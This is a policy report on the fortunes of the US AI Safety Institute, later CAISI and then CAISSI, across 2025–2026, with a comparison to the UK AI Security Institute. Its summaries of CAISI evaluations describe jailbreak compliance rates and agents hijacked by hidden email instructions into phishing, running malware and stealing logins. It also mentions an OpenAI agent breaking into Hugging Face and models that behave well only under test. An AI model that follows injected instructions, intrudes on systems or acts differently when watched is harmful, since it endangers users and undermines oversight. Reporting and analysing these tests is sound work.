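For a few weeks in February 2025, the institute was in more danger of losing its staff than of closing. It had about 30 employees in Washington and San Francisco, some of them recruited from Stanford and MIT, according to Bloomberg Law's *Role of AI Safety Institute Uncertain After Trump Repeals EO* (2025). Kelly left on February 5 (Insurance Journal, 2025). The institute's staff were not invited to that month's AI summit in Paris, where Vice President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety".

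The administration was firing probationary employees, recent hires with less job protection, across the government. Most of the institute's staff were probationary because the office was so new, as Axios (2025) pointed out. A young office is therefore more vulnerable than its legal footing suggests, since a new government can dismiss nearly everyone in it at once.

On February 19, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that NIST was preparing to cut 497 people and that this would leave the institute "gutted". Fortune (2025) wrote that it seemed "effectively done for".

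The cuts that followed on March 3 were about a seventh of that size. NIST dismissed 73 probationary employees, according to Axios (2025), 42 of them from the offices that carry out the CHIPS Act, the law that subsidizes American chip making. None of the 73 were technical staff, so the institute's testers kept their jobs in this round, though it's unclear whether any of the other 31 people worked in its administration or policy roles. There appears to be no public count of how many staff chose to leave after Kelly did.

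### The old and new missions

Lutnick announced the new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, on June 3, 2025. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* had earlier described a draft press release in which the administration kept "safety" in the name and gave the office largely the same duties as before. In Lutnick's final statement, "safety" appears only as part of the old name.

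The old mission was spread over several documents from 2023 and 2024, while the new one fits on a page. They compare as follows:

| Subject | AI Safety Institute, 2023–24 | Lutnick's statement, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Advance the science of AI safety | Evaluate and enhance American innovation while keeping AI secure |
| Agreements with developers | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Role toward industry | Government's main contact for voluntary testing | Government's main contact for testing and joint research |
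| Dangers to test for | Cyber, biological, chemical, nuclear and others | "Demonstrable risks", such as cyber, biological and chemical |
| Guidelines | Safety and testing of models | Security of AI systems, plus help with voluntary standards |
| Discrimination by algorithms | Included | Absent |
| Authenticating AI-generated content | Included | Absent |
| Privacy-preserving AI | Included | Absent |
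| Foreign AI systems | No separate task | Assess their abilities, adoption, backdoors and political influence |
| Work abroad | Share safety practices with allied institutes | Oppose unnecessary foreign regulation and secure US dominance of standards |

The rows on discrimination, authentication and privacy come from the list of the institute's founding tasks in Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023). The old aim is one of three goals in NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*.

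In June 2025, Lutnick made the center the "primary point of contact" for AI companies. Biden had already given the institute that role in an October 2024 national security memorandum, according to the Center for AI Policy's *It's Time for Congress to Support the AI Safety Institute*. The memorandum also required the institute to test at least two leading models within 180 days.

The loss of the work on discrimination and fake content was real, but probably smaller in practice than on paper. Even before the renaming, Bloomberg Law described the institute's main focus as risks to public safety and national security. With about 30 people, it could not have done everything in its founding plan. Still, an office instructed to study discrimination might eventually do so, and the center no longer had that instruction after June 2025.

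The change is harder to judge for dangers that come from a model's own behavior. In his statement, Lutnick tells the center to look for "covert, malicious behavior" in the AI systems of foreign adversaries. An American model that behaved well in tests and badly afterward doesn't clearly fit any line of the new mission. The words "such as" leave room to study it, but staff would have to persuade their superiors that the risk was demonstrable.

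The clearest reversal concerns foreign regulation, though the old and new jobs can overlap, because shared testing methods may save a company from repeating the same test in several countries. The technical cooperation also continued. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* describes testing practices agreed with other governments. It credits the center with founding the network in November 2024, but uses the name the center received in 2025.

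### Testing methods and guidance

A mission statement doesn't show what staff do all day. The center's publications are better evidence, and they continued in similar areas after June 2025. NIST's running list of its work shows that the institute had released a second draft of guidelines for developers and an article on AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for a user. Under the new name, the center published:

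- A report on the statistics of AI testing, which argues that evaluators should state the assumptions they use to interpret scores. Without them, a gap of a few points between two models may only reflect which questions the testers happened to choose.
- A report on monitoring AI systems after release, based on workshops and a review of the research.
- Draft practices for automated benchmark tests, in which software gives a model many tasks and scores the results.

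The renamed institute also launched an initiative on standards for AI agents. None of this work had to be described as "safety" work, and much of it would probably have suited the old institute.

Two smaller agreements extended the testing work. ExecutiveGov reported that under one of them, the center began working in March 2026 with OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds software for analyzing data without exposing it. Such software could let an evaluator keep its test questions secret while the company being tested keeps its model private. The center's mission text no longer mentioned privacy-preserving technology, but the center returned to it because it was useful for testing.

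The other agreement was a memorandum with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the federal government. Under it, the center supports testing models for USAi, a government platform that gives federal employees access to AI tools. The old institute mostly tested what harm people could do with a model, but a purchasing agency also needs to know whether the model works well.

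The center had little money for a growing list of tasks. IFP, a think tank that favors more funding for the center, put the center's operating budget at $15 million a year and estimated that it would need at least $84 million to do everything related to AI readiness in the AI Action Plan. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* put the budget at roughly a tenth of its British counterpart's, but described the center's evaluations as consistently rigorous.

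### The interagency group that kept growing

Some tests require expertise that an AI office doesn't have. For example, testers need a biologist to judge whether a model's instructions for making a pathogen would work, and that biologist may need access to classified information. In November 2024 the institute set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce to bring in such experts from other agencies.

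NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members, including the Defense Department and its National Security Agency, the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health. The institute chaired the taskforce, which was to develop new tests and run joint exercises in which experts would try to make models misbehave.

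TRAINS kept its name and continued to grow under the renamed center, with participants from more than ten agencies by May 2026. It may have helped that TRAINS implemented Biden's national security memorandum, which Trump did not revoke along with the AI order in January 2025. Its subject probably helped more, because few officials in any administration would object to finding out whether a model could help someone build a chemical weapon.

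Membership in TRAINS also gave other agencies a reason to keep the center open. If the Commerce Department had closed it, the Energy and Defense departments would have lost a convenient way to access commercial models. There is no public record of either department defending the center, though, so this incentive may not have mattered in 2025.

### The evaluations of Chinese models

The center published its first evaluation of Chinese models in September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Some of the benchmarks were public, and the center had built others with universities and federal agencies.

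The best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and hacking tasks than DeepSeek's best model. In security tests, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests that used a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get around a model's refusals. The American models complied with 8%.

The center also tested how easily agents could be hijacked by hidden instructions. For example, an agent sorting a user's email might open a message with hidden instructions to send the user's passwords to a stranger. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than those built on leading American models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

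These are the kinds of tests an AI safety institute would run, but the presentation was more political. Lutnick said the report showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The center also measured how often the models repeated misleading claims from the Chinese Communist Party, and found that DeepSeek's models did so four times as often as the American ones.

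A second evaluation, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, covers a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November 2025. It was the most capable Chinese model at the time, but the center called it "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek's V3.1, particularly in hacking and mathematics. The published scores partly support that description. Kimi and V3.1 tied at 40% on one of the two hacking tests, but on the other Kimi scored 50.5% and V3.1 scored 36.7%, a larger gain than "modest" suggests. Kimi also beat all three American models in the comparison on one set of competition math problems.

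The center published results favorable to a Chinese model, although its wording understated them. It also reused methods from one evaluation to the next. The Kimi report refers readers to the DeepSeek report for its methodology, and warns that the two sets of censorship scores aren't directly comparable because the center had added questions. An office that had lost its skilled staff would have struggled to stay that consistent.

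The center continued the series in April 2026, when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and found it about eight months behind the leading American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

All the full evaluations the center published in its first year under the new name appear to be of Chinese models, with American models included for comparison. This is partly because anyone could download the Chinese models and test them without the developer's permission. As a result, outsiders learned more about DeepSeek's weaknesses than about those of the American models that most federal agencies were likely to use.

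### Agreements with American developers

Most testing of American models happened in private, under agreements with their developers. The 2024 memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI covered research on how to evaluate models and reduce their risks. The institute also planned to suggest safety improvements to both companies, with help from its British counterpart. Neither company ended its partnership after the renaming.

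When the center added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026, NIST said in its announcement that developers often give the center versions of their models with some or all of the safeguards removed. If a tester asks an ordinary model how to make a nerve agent and it refuses, the tester learns only that the safeguard worked this time. Testing a version without safeguards shows what the model could explain if someone got past them.

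The agreements also support testing in classified environments. Lutnick's 2025 statement had put the center in charge of unclassified evaluations only, so its testing role may have widened after the renaming. Classified testing lets experts compare a model's answers with secret knowledge about weapons, but it makes the results harder to publish.

By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, and Biden's memorandum had required at least two. This suggests that testing grew, but NIST didn't say how many of these evaluations took place before the renaming or how thorough they were. A week of work by ten specialists and an afternoon of automated tests could both count as one evaluation.

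The wording of the feedback's purpose also changed. In 2024 the institute was going to advise on "potential safety improvements", while the 2026 announcement refers to "voluntary product improvements". In practice these may be the same, because a developer that learns its model reveals too much about pathogens will probably fix that fault under either description.

NIST appears not to have published the renegotiated terms of the Anthropic and OpenAI agreements, so outsiders can't tell whether the companies gave up or gained anything in return for staying.

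### The consortium that went quiet

The institute's other link to industry, the AI Safety Institute Consortium, fared worse. Its companies, universities and nonprofits worked on methods for measuring AI, mostly under research agreements with NIST. It started work in January 2024 and grew to about 280 members. But FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* notes that NIST never shared records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments, so the group's output was unclear even before Trump took office.

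In March 2025, before the institute was renamed, NIST sent members a new agreement that left out earlier references to "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness", according to *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, a Wired story reprinted by EMEA Tribune. The new agreement also dropped the development of tools for tracing where content came from and labeling it as synthetic. It added a request to prioritize "reducing ideological bias", which echoed Trump's order of January 23.

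NIST renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium on May 29, 2026, invited new members, and announced that it was "restarting" the task group on chemical and biological security. Two months later, NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* predicted that the consortium's activities would "resume in earnest" in August. Both phrases imply that at least some of the work had stopped. The consortium therefore kept its legal existence and member list through the transition but lost time on a subject that both administrations considered important.

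The skills NIST wanted also changed. In 2023 it asked for expertise in responsible AI, in how people and AI work together, and in "socio-technical" methods, which study an AI system along with the people and institutions around it. NIST's later list drops all three and adds security vulnerabilities, deployment, workforce skills and psychometrics (the science of designing tests of ability). Both lists include measurement, system design, interpretability and economic analysis. By October 2026 NIST had replaced "AI" with "super intelligence" throughout the list, and the consortium's purpose had changed from enabling safe and trustworthy AI, as it was in 2023, to promoting the development of super intelligence.

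Some of the older concerns survived in the six task groups announced in May 2026. One group was to help assess the risks and impacts of AI, and another was to work with an intelligence research agency on misinformation, leaks of sensitive information and faulty reasoning. The other four were to cover draft standards, evaluation methods, documentation, and chemical and biological security.

Existing members of the consortium didn't have to reapply, but they had to sign an amended agreement. It limits what they can say publicly about the consortium to a short approved text and requires them to send any outside article to NIST for clearance. These rules may prevent companies from using NIST's name in advertising. They also make it harder for members to tell the public what the consortium has achieved or that it is doing too little.

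### Did the core work continue?

Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the renaming as "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name", according to MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. His group had campaigned for the institute, so it had a reason to call the outcome a success, but events over the following year mostly supported his view on national security testing. The center kept its two original partners, added three more, enlarged TRAINS and published detailed evaluations.

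Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics*, argued a month after the change that it was much more than a new label. They wrote that security problems are easier to measure, but that a commitment to safety also covers long-term risks and broader harm to society. In their analysis of 10,068 public comments on the AI Action Plan, almost 94% of the civil society respondents emphasized the public interest, responsible AI and safety. This shows that the new priorities were unpopular with those groups, but not how much work the center abandoned, and it was too early to know that when they wrote.

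The two views mostly concern different work, and each is largely right about its own part. Testing for cyber, biological and chemical dangers survived the change of government and probably expanded, but the renamed center dropped the founding tasks on discrimination and synthetic content.

Others could still do some of the abandoned work. Universities can test a released model for discrimination, and NIST's own program on the risks and impacts of AI continued, but they usually lack early access. The center could get a model before release and without its safeguards, but its mission no longer included checking how that model would treat, for example, job applicants of different races. Researchers who wanted to check that would generally have to wait until the public was already using the model.

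## What changed at the US center in 2026 with no change of president?

The US center kept most of its testing work through the 2025 change of government. The following year was in some ways harder, although the president and ruling party stayed the same. Between April and November 2026, the center lost two directors, the president gave other agencies the lead in judging which AI models were best at hacking, and officials told the center to stop publishing its reports on models.

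### A director for four days

In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the center. Burns lasted four days, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

The department said it chose someone else while Burns was still going through onboarding, and an official thanked Burns for being willing to serve, according to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026). MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* relays a blunter explanation from The Washington Post, that the White House had realized Burns used to work for Anthropic.

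Anthropic was in a dispute with the administration at the time. It had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology without restrictions, and Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, had declared the company a "supply chain risk". But the company was also one of the center's first two partners, and the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, was reportedly using Anthropic's new Mythos model.

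Burns's time at Anthropic was public knowledge, so Commerce presumably knew about it when it made the choice. If the Post's account is right, the White House overruled the department on who should lead one of Commerce's offices. The episode may have made the job harder to fill. People who know how to test the most advanced models have often worked at one of the few companies that build them, and any of those companies could fall out with the government next.

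Chris Fall, who got the job instead, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. The center kept working with companies despite the change of director, and in May it announced agreements with three more developers.

### Who reviews a model under Executive Order 14409

CBS News reported that Trump was expected to sign an order on advanced AI in May but postponed it, saying parts of it could get in the way of America's lead over China. He signed a revised version on June 2. It provides for a month of early government access to new models, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

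The text of Executive Order 14409, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), puts the Treasury, the NSA and CISA in charge of reviewing advanced models. They have to consult NIST, the center's parent, along with several White House officials. The review has four steps:

1. Tests. The agencies develop a classified way to measure how good AI models are at hacking, and set a threshold.
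2. Designation. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building crosses the threshold. If the NSA's director decides that it does, the model becomes a "covered frontier model".
3. Early access. The developer can let the government examine the model for up to 30 days, under rules that protect the company's secrets.
4. Trusted partners. The developer and the government choose who else gets the model early. These might be banks or power companies, which could use it to find and fix their own weaknesses before attackers have anything as good.

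The 30 days are counted back from the model's release to trusted partners, which may come well before its public release. If a developer plans to give a model to a group of banks on October 1 and to the public on November 1, the government's access would begin around September 1, two months before the public's.

Developers can skip this process, and under the order, nothing in it authorizes a mandatory license, permit or government clearance for releasing a model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the process could have gaps if major developers decline to take part, or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. But the government also had tougher tools. The same analysis mentions that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities.

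Trump's order gave NIST a small role. The lead agencies had to consult it when they designed the tests and the framework, but the NSA's director doesn't have to consult it before designating a model. The center had been testing models for hacking ability since the Biden administration, and its 2024 memoranda already gave it access to major models before release. The order therefore created a second way to do much the same work, with other agencies in charge.

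The NSA knows far more than NIST about how governments break into computers, which is a good reason to involve it. But this doesn't explain why NIST had so little say, since the center already ran a taskforce that included the NSA and could test models in classified settings.

The order's tests also cover only hacking. They would miss a model that was mediocre at hacking but good at explaining how to make a pathogen, so this process added no competitor to the center's biological and chemical testing.

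### The clearinghouse

The order also created the Treasury's AI cybersecurity clearinghouse. AI models can now search software for flaws much faster than people can. Without coordination, three companies may search the same hospital records program and report the same flaw, while nobody checks another program. The clearinghouse is supposed to divide up the searching and help distribute the fixes.

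PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* reports that the White House announced the clearinghouse as Gold Eagle and did not list the center among the agencies developing it. This was a smaller loss for the center than the NSA's new role, because the center measures what models can do and never had Gold Eagle's job of using models to repair other people's software.

Funding may also be a problem for Gold Eagle. The order relies on funds that agencies already have, and the Congressional Research Service found that the Treasury had not specifically requested any for the clearinghouse in fiscal year 2027.

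### What the center stopped publishing

On June 9, a week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the center to pause its public reports on AI models while the government put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays the story, names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of them. The center could still test models and work with other agencies.

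The instruction came as officials worried that models like Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a report explaining exactly how to get hacking help from a model would be useful to attackers. A test score reveals much less, so the center could have published scores while withholding the details.

Rivalry between agencies seems to have played a part. The Journal called the order a win for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The newspaper's unnamed sources said some officials believed the order gave a new group work the center was already doing. A White House spokeswoman replied that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

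A senator from the president's own party also objected to the halt. On June 26 Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. He argued that the center's findings help researchers outside the government and that its reports on DeepSeek helped businesses avoid insecure Chinese models (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026). He praised the NSA's expertise and wanted the center to work with the agency and publish "to the extent possible". The press release, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, presents publication as a way to keep America's lead in AI.

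The center didn't go silent, though. NIST lists several publications from after the instruction:

| Publication | Date in 2026 | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 1, before the halt | A Chinese model |
| Assessment of GLM-5.2 | After the model's release on June 16 | A Chinese model |
| Joint work with the UK AI Security Institute | Between the two GLM assessments | Cooperation with an ally |
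| Assessment of GLM-5.3 | After the model's release on August 14 | A Chinese model |
| Practices for handling incidents while training and testing AI | Autumn, under the center's new name | Guidance |
| Draft on uplift studies | November 24 | Testing methods |

NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is open for comment until February 22, 2027. Uplift is the amount by which AI improves a person's ability to do something, such as planning a cyberattack. In a simple uplift study, one group uses an AI model and another uses only ordinary tools, and researchers compare how well they do.

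Given this list, the Associated Press went too far when it wrote on November 8 that the center had stopped publishing its research. The center kept publishing guidance, and it either resumed its reports on Chinese models or never fully stopped them. No one appears to have explained publicly why the two GLM reports were acceptable. One likely reason is that the Chinese developer, Z.ai, lets anyone download both models, so the center had no partner's secrets to protect. The reports also suited an administration that wanted to show how American and Chinese models compared.

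Outsiders did not get full evaluations of American companies' unreleased models. But the center had published little of that kind since it was renamed in 2025, when it shifted its full public evaluations to Chinese models, so the halt took away less existing information than the headlines implied. The halt probably had a larger effect on what the center might have published next, because it came five weeks after the center announced its new agreements with American developers.

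### The second departure

Fall resigned on July 20, three months after taking the job. Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026) quotes no reason from Fall, but a Commerce official told the outlet that the appointment was always meant to be temporary. Arvind Raman took over as acting director of the center. He had become director of NIST only on June 30 and was formerly an engineering dean at Purdue University.

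The official's explanation is plausible, since the department needed someone quickly in April, but it doesn't explain why no successor was ready. The department expected to announce one within weeks, but the center still had no permanent director in November.

The center also had no obvious protector in the White House. PYMNTS reports that David Sacks left as the president's AI adviser in March and that nobody had replaced him when Fall resigned.

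Johnson's *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months* described the center in July as a "key hub" for assessing AI threats and said the White House had elevated its work. This is hard, but not impossible, to reconcile with the June order, since officials can rely heavily on a small office's test results while giving it little authority and not letting it publish them.

### A framework that companies could read but not keep

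The agencies had until August 1 to turn the order's outline into a working framework for developers. On August 3 the White House said it had met the deadline but would not disclose the framework's contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft.

The next day officials showed the final text to a group of companies, which could not scan or photograph it, as Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) later reported. Most of what the public knows comes from people briefed on that meeting, who described the text to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026):

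- The framework covers only closed models, which the developer keeps on its own systems. It excludes open models, which anyone can download.
- A covered model must have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but the framework doesn't clearly define either condition.
- The government keeps the model in a high-security environment, limits which employees can use it and logs their access.
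- Officials from several parts of the administration conduct the review, so no single office is responsible for it.

One person told Axios that the definition amounted to the government telling developers they would know a frontier model when they were making one. This may work for the three or four largest companies, but a smaller developer can't easily tell whether it qualifies. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that smaller labs were unhappy. Much of the industry didn't know the thresholds or which trusted partners would get early access. Allied governments and outside researchers didn't know either, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

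The order requires secrecy for the hacking tests but not for the framework. A White House official defended the decision not to publish it, telling Axios that unclassified material wasn't necessarily something to "broadcast" to everyone. Forlini (2026) reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that only selected companies would know the details. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

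Secrecy also makes the framework fragile. If a later government changed or dropped an unpublished framework, few people outside the participating companies could tell what had changed. The companies would also have trouble telling, because those at the August meeting had to rely partly on memory.

The final text also left out any process for companies to report accidents publicly. This gap became obvious after an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The center's autumn guidance on incidents partly addressed the gap by advising developers on how to prepare and respond, but it does not require them to report incidents to anyone.

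By then AI developers could approach the government through at least two channels. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still describes the center as industry's "primary point of contact" for testing commercial systems. A developer whose new model was unusually good at hacking could go to the center under its existing agreement, to the agencies running the June framework, or to both. In 2025, companies had hoped the center would spare them that choice.

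### The third name

On September 29 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "super intelligence" and "SI" in websites, reports, letters and other documents that are not statutes (White House, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, 2026). The center therefore became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

Researchers usually use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that is smarter than people at nearly everything. Trump's order defines the term much more broadly, as whatever existing law already calls artificial intelligence (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). A simple program that recommends which patients to see first could count. Legal definitions stayed the same for the time being (Dickey, *AI by any other name?*), but the order gave the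 president's science adviser 60 days to draft a new one (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*).

The center's duties barely changed. Its mission text under the new name uses "SI" in place of "AI" but otherwise closely follows the June 2025 version, which was reproduced by SSTI, a nonprofit that tracks research policy. The 2025 renaming mattered more because it came with a new mission.

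The renaming still caused some problems. The center's earlier technical reports are in the NIST AI 800 series, but the November draft is SP 2400-801, so researchers following the work have to connect two sets of labels and three names for the office. Other agencies used the new term inconsistently. Giella found both "Super Intelligence" and "AI" on a single State Department page, and California's governor ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". A later president could revoke the federal order, which might give the center a fourth name.

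### A task force without CISA

On October 4 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force. Its leaders are Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, according to Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026). Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that the group would consult companies, consumers and religious organizations. The group adopted its charter in mid-October, according to Gold's *White House's AI task force gets to work* (2026), and later announced guidance for companies on AI compliance.

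CISA was missing from the public discussion of the task force, although four months earlier Trump had made it one of the three lead agencies for reviewing AI models. In *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026), experts said the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA.

Their concern is reasonable because CISA runs those operators' ANCHOR-CI councils. The task force could still call a power company directly. But to get a joint recommendation from the whole electricity sector, it would have to use CISA's councils or find another legal basis. By creating a new group for AI, the White House risked the same problem that the Department of Homeland Security had just spent 16 months fixing.

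### An informal line to the White House

In the same period, the center's chain of command became less clear. On November 8, the Associated Press reported that the government had asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, ABC News, 2026). The story relied on two anonymous former officials.

Critics feared that the White House would tone down the center's findings to please the technology industry, while supporters thought the center might gain prominence and money. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, told the Associated Press that she hoped such institutions would have nonpartisan or bipartisan experts.

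The supporters' argument has some force, because the center's formal independence did not protect it in June. An office with no advocate in the White House can easily lose its work to agencies with powerful leaders. However, the instruction to stop publishing came partly from Cairncross, whose office is part of the White House, so being closer to the White House would not necessarily have helped. Whether it helps probably depends on which office the staff report to and whether that office wants the results published.

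The center is still legally part of NIST, so its research contracts with companies remain valid. But the arrangement is informal and leaves little on paper. If a White House official asked the center to delay a report, Congress and the companies might never find out, and no published rule would limit what the official could request. As of November, the promised benefits were still only predictions.

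### How 2026 differed from 2025

The center's setbacks in the two years had different causes, as far as the public record shows:

| Setback | When | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of work on discrimination and synthetic content | March to June 2025 | Change of party |
| Removal of Burns | April 2026 | The White House's dispute with Anthropic |
| Loss of the lead in judging hacking ability | June 2026 | Rivalry between agencies, and more dangerous models |
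| Halt to some public reports | June 2026 | Rivalry between agencies, and more dangerous models |
| Resignation of Fall | July 2026 | Unclear |
| Third name | Autumn 2026 | The president's preference |
| Informal reporting to the White House | Autumn 2026 | Unclear, possibly a contest over who controls AI policy |

The change of party had mainly affected which subjects the center studied. In 2026 officials disagreed about who should run the testing and who should see the results, though nobody in power seems to have objected to the testing itself. The center was vulnerable in that dispute because its work had become more valuable.

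Rivalry may not explain as much as the table suggests. Accounts of it come largely from unnamed sources, and people who lost an argument have more reason to talk to reporters than those who won. AI models also became much better at hacking in 2026, so another administration might have turned to the NSA even without rivalry. The best evidence for rivalry is that the order gave NIST such a small role even though the center already had the agreements, the methods and a working taskforce with the NSA.

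Statistics on agency survival would not capture any of this, because by Lewis's measures the center did not have a friendly president in either year and survived both. The difference between the two years also affects how easily a later government could undo the damage. The administration could appoint a director, let the center publish and give NIST a larger role without Congress. But it would have to hire people who know how to do the work on discrimination before it could restore that work.

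## How have AI safety institutes in other countries fared?

Britain's AI institute has been through a change of governing party and then a change of prime minister, and came out of both with more money and more technical staff. Its American counterpart ended 2026 with an acting director and a small budget. The worst interruption to the British institute's work came from the US government.

The British institute should have been in danger by the measures in Lewis's study of US agencies, because full control of it passed from one party to another. A Conservative government with a majority in Parliament founded the institute in November 2023. Eight months later, a Labour government with a bigger majority took over the institute, which no statute protected.

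### From Sunak's taskforce to Labour's Security Institute

Rishi Sunak's government built the UK's AI Safety Institute out of a taskforce in 2023, with the technology investor Ian Hogarth as chair. The institute was to test advanced models, do basic research on AI safety and exchange information with other governments. The planned tests covered dangerous abilities such as helping with weapons, harm to society and the chance that people would lose control of an AI system.

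Labour won the July 2024 election and kept the institute, its chair and its voluntary arrangements with developers. Its manifesto also called for binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models. That November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said a new law would make the companies' voluntary commitments binding and give the institute more independence from ministers.

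Peter Kyle, the UK technology secretary, renamed the country's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Labour had then been in power for seven months, so the change of government was at most an indirect cause. Kyle said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The announcement came less than four weeks after President Trump took office, and less than four months before the US institute also dropped "safety" from its name. The timing suggests that ministers took the new American government into account, though Kyle presented the change as a way to protect the public.

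The British and American institutes dropped similar work, but the British AI Security Institute still lists alignment and control among its research areas. This research seeks ways to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend and to contain them if they don't. The American institute's mission statement doesn't make clear whether it covers this subject.

### Staff, money and tests

An older recruitment text from the AI Security Institute mentions "over 30 technical staff". By June 2026 the figure was more than 100. The older text is undated, so it's hard to say how much of the growth happened under each party, but most of it probably came under Labour, because the institute was so young at the election.

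The budget is harder to compare over time. Araujo and colleagues listed a budget of £100 million until 2030, which would be less than £20 million a year. But Sunak's government had promised to continue the taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year until the end of the decade if the institute still needed it, so £100 million probably understates the original plan.

According to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, the US center's current budget of $10 million a year is about one eighth of its British counterpart's. That implies a British budget of roughly $80 million, or £60 million. If IFP's higher estimate of $15 million for the US center is right, the British budget is closer to five times as large.

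The gap may be about to widen. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute in October. It doesn't give the period the money covers, so the sum can't be added to the annual budget. It is worth about $161 million at the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, or 16 years of the US center's funding.

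The British institute, with its larger staff, has kept testing models. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report carried by The Star in May 2026, describes four of the institute's experts trying to trick a chatbot into explaining how to make anthrax. That month the institute also published findings that the length of the cyber tasks leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that most of the newest models were well above that trend. The US center published little that would let outsiders compare the leading American models in this way.

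| | UK, before the July 2024 election | UK, late 2026 | US center, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | AI Safety Institute | AI Security Institute | CAISSI, its third name |
| Created by statute | No | No | No |
| Yearly budget | Unclear | About £60 million, plus a share of the new £120 million | $10 million (about £7.5 million) |
| Staff | More than 30 technical staff (undated) | More than 100 technical staff | About 30 in total in early 2025 |
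| Leadership | Permanent chair | Two directors | Acting director, who also runs NIST |
| Companies' participation | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary |

### A new prime minister and an accident

By September 2026 Andy Burnham, also of Labour, had become prime minister. He gave the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat at the cabinet table. The institute's leadership changed at about the same time. Adam Beaumont, formerly the chief AI officer of the intelligence agency GCHQ, had joined in 2025 (Beaumont, 2025, *Our 2025 year in review*) and was still interim director in June 2026. By late September Henry de Zoete was director, and in November he and Burnikell jointly signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* as directors (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026).

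De Zoete, who ran the institute under a Labour government, had been Sunak's AI adviser in 2023, when the Conservatives were setting it up. That April, the White House had reportedly rejected a director because of which AI company the person had worked at.

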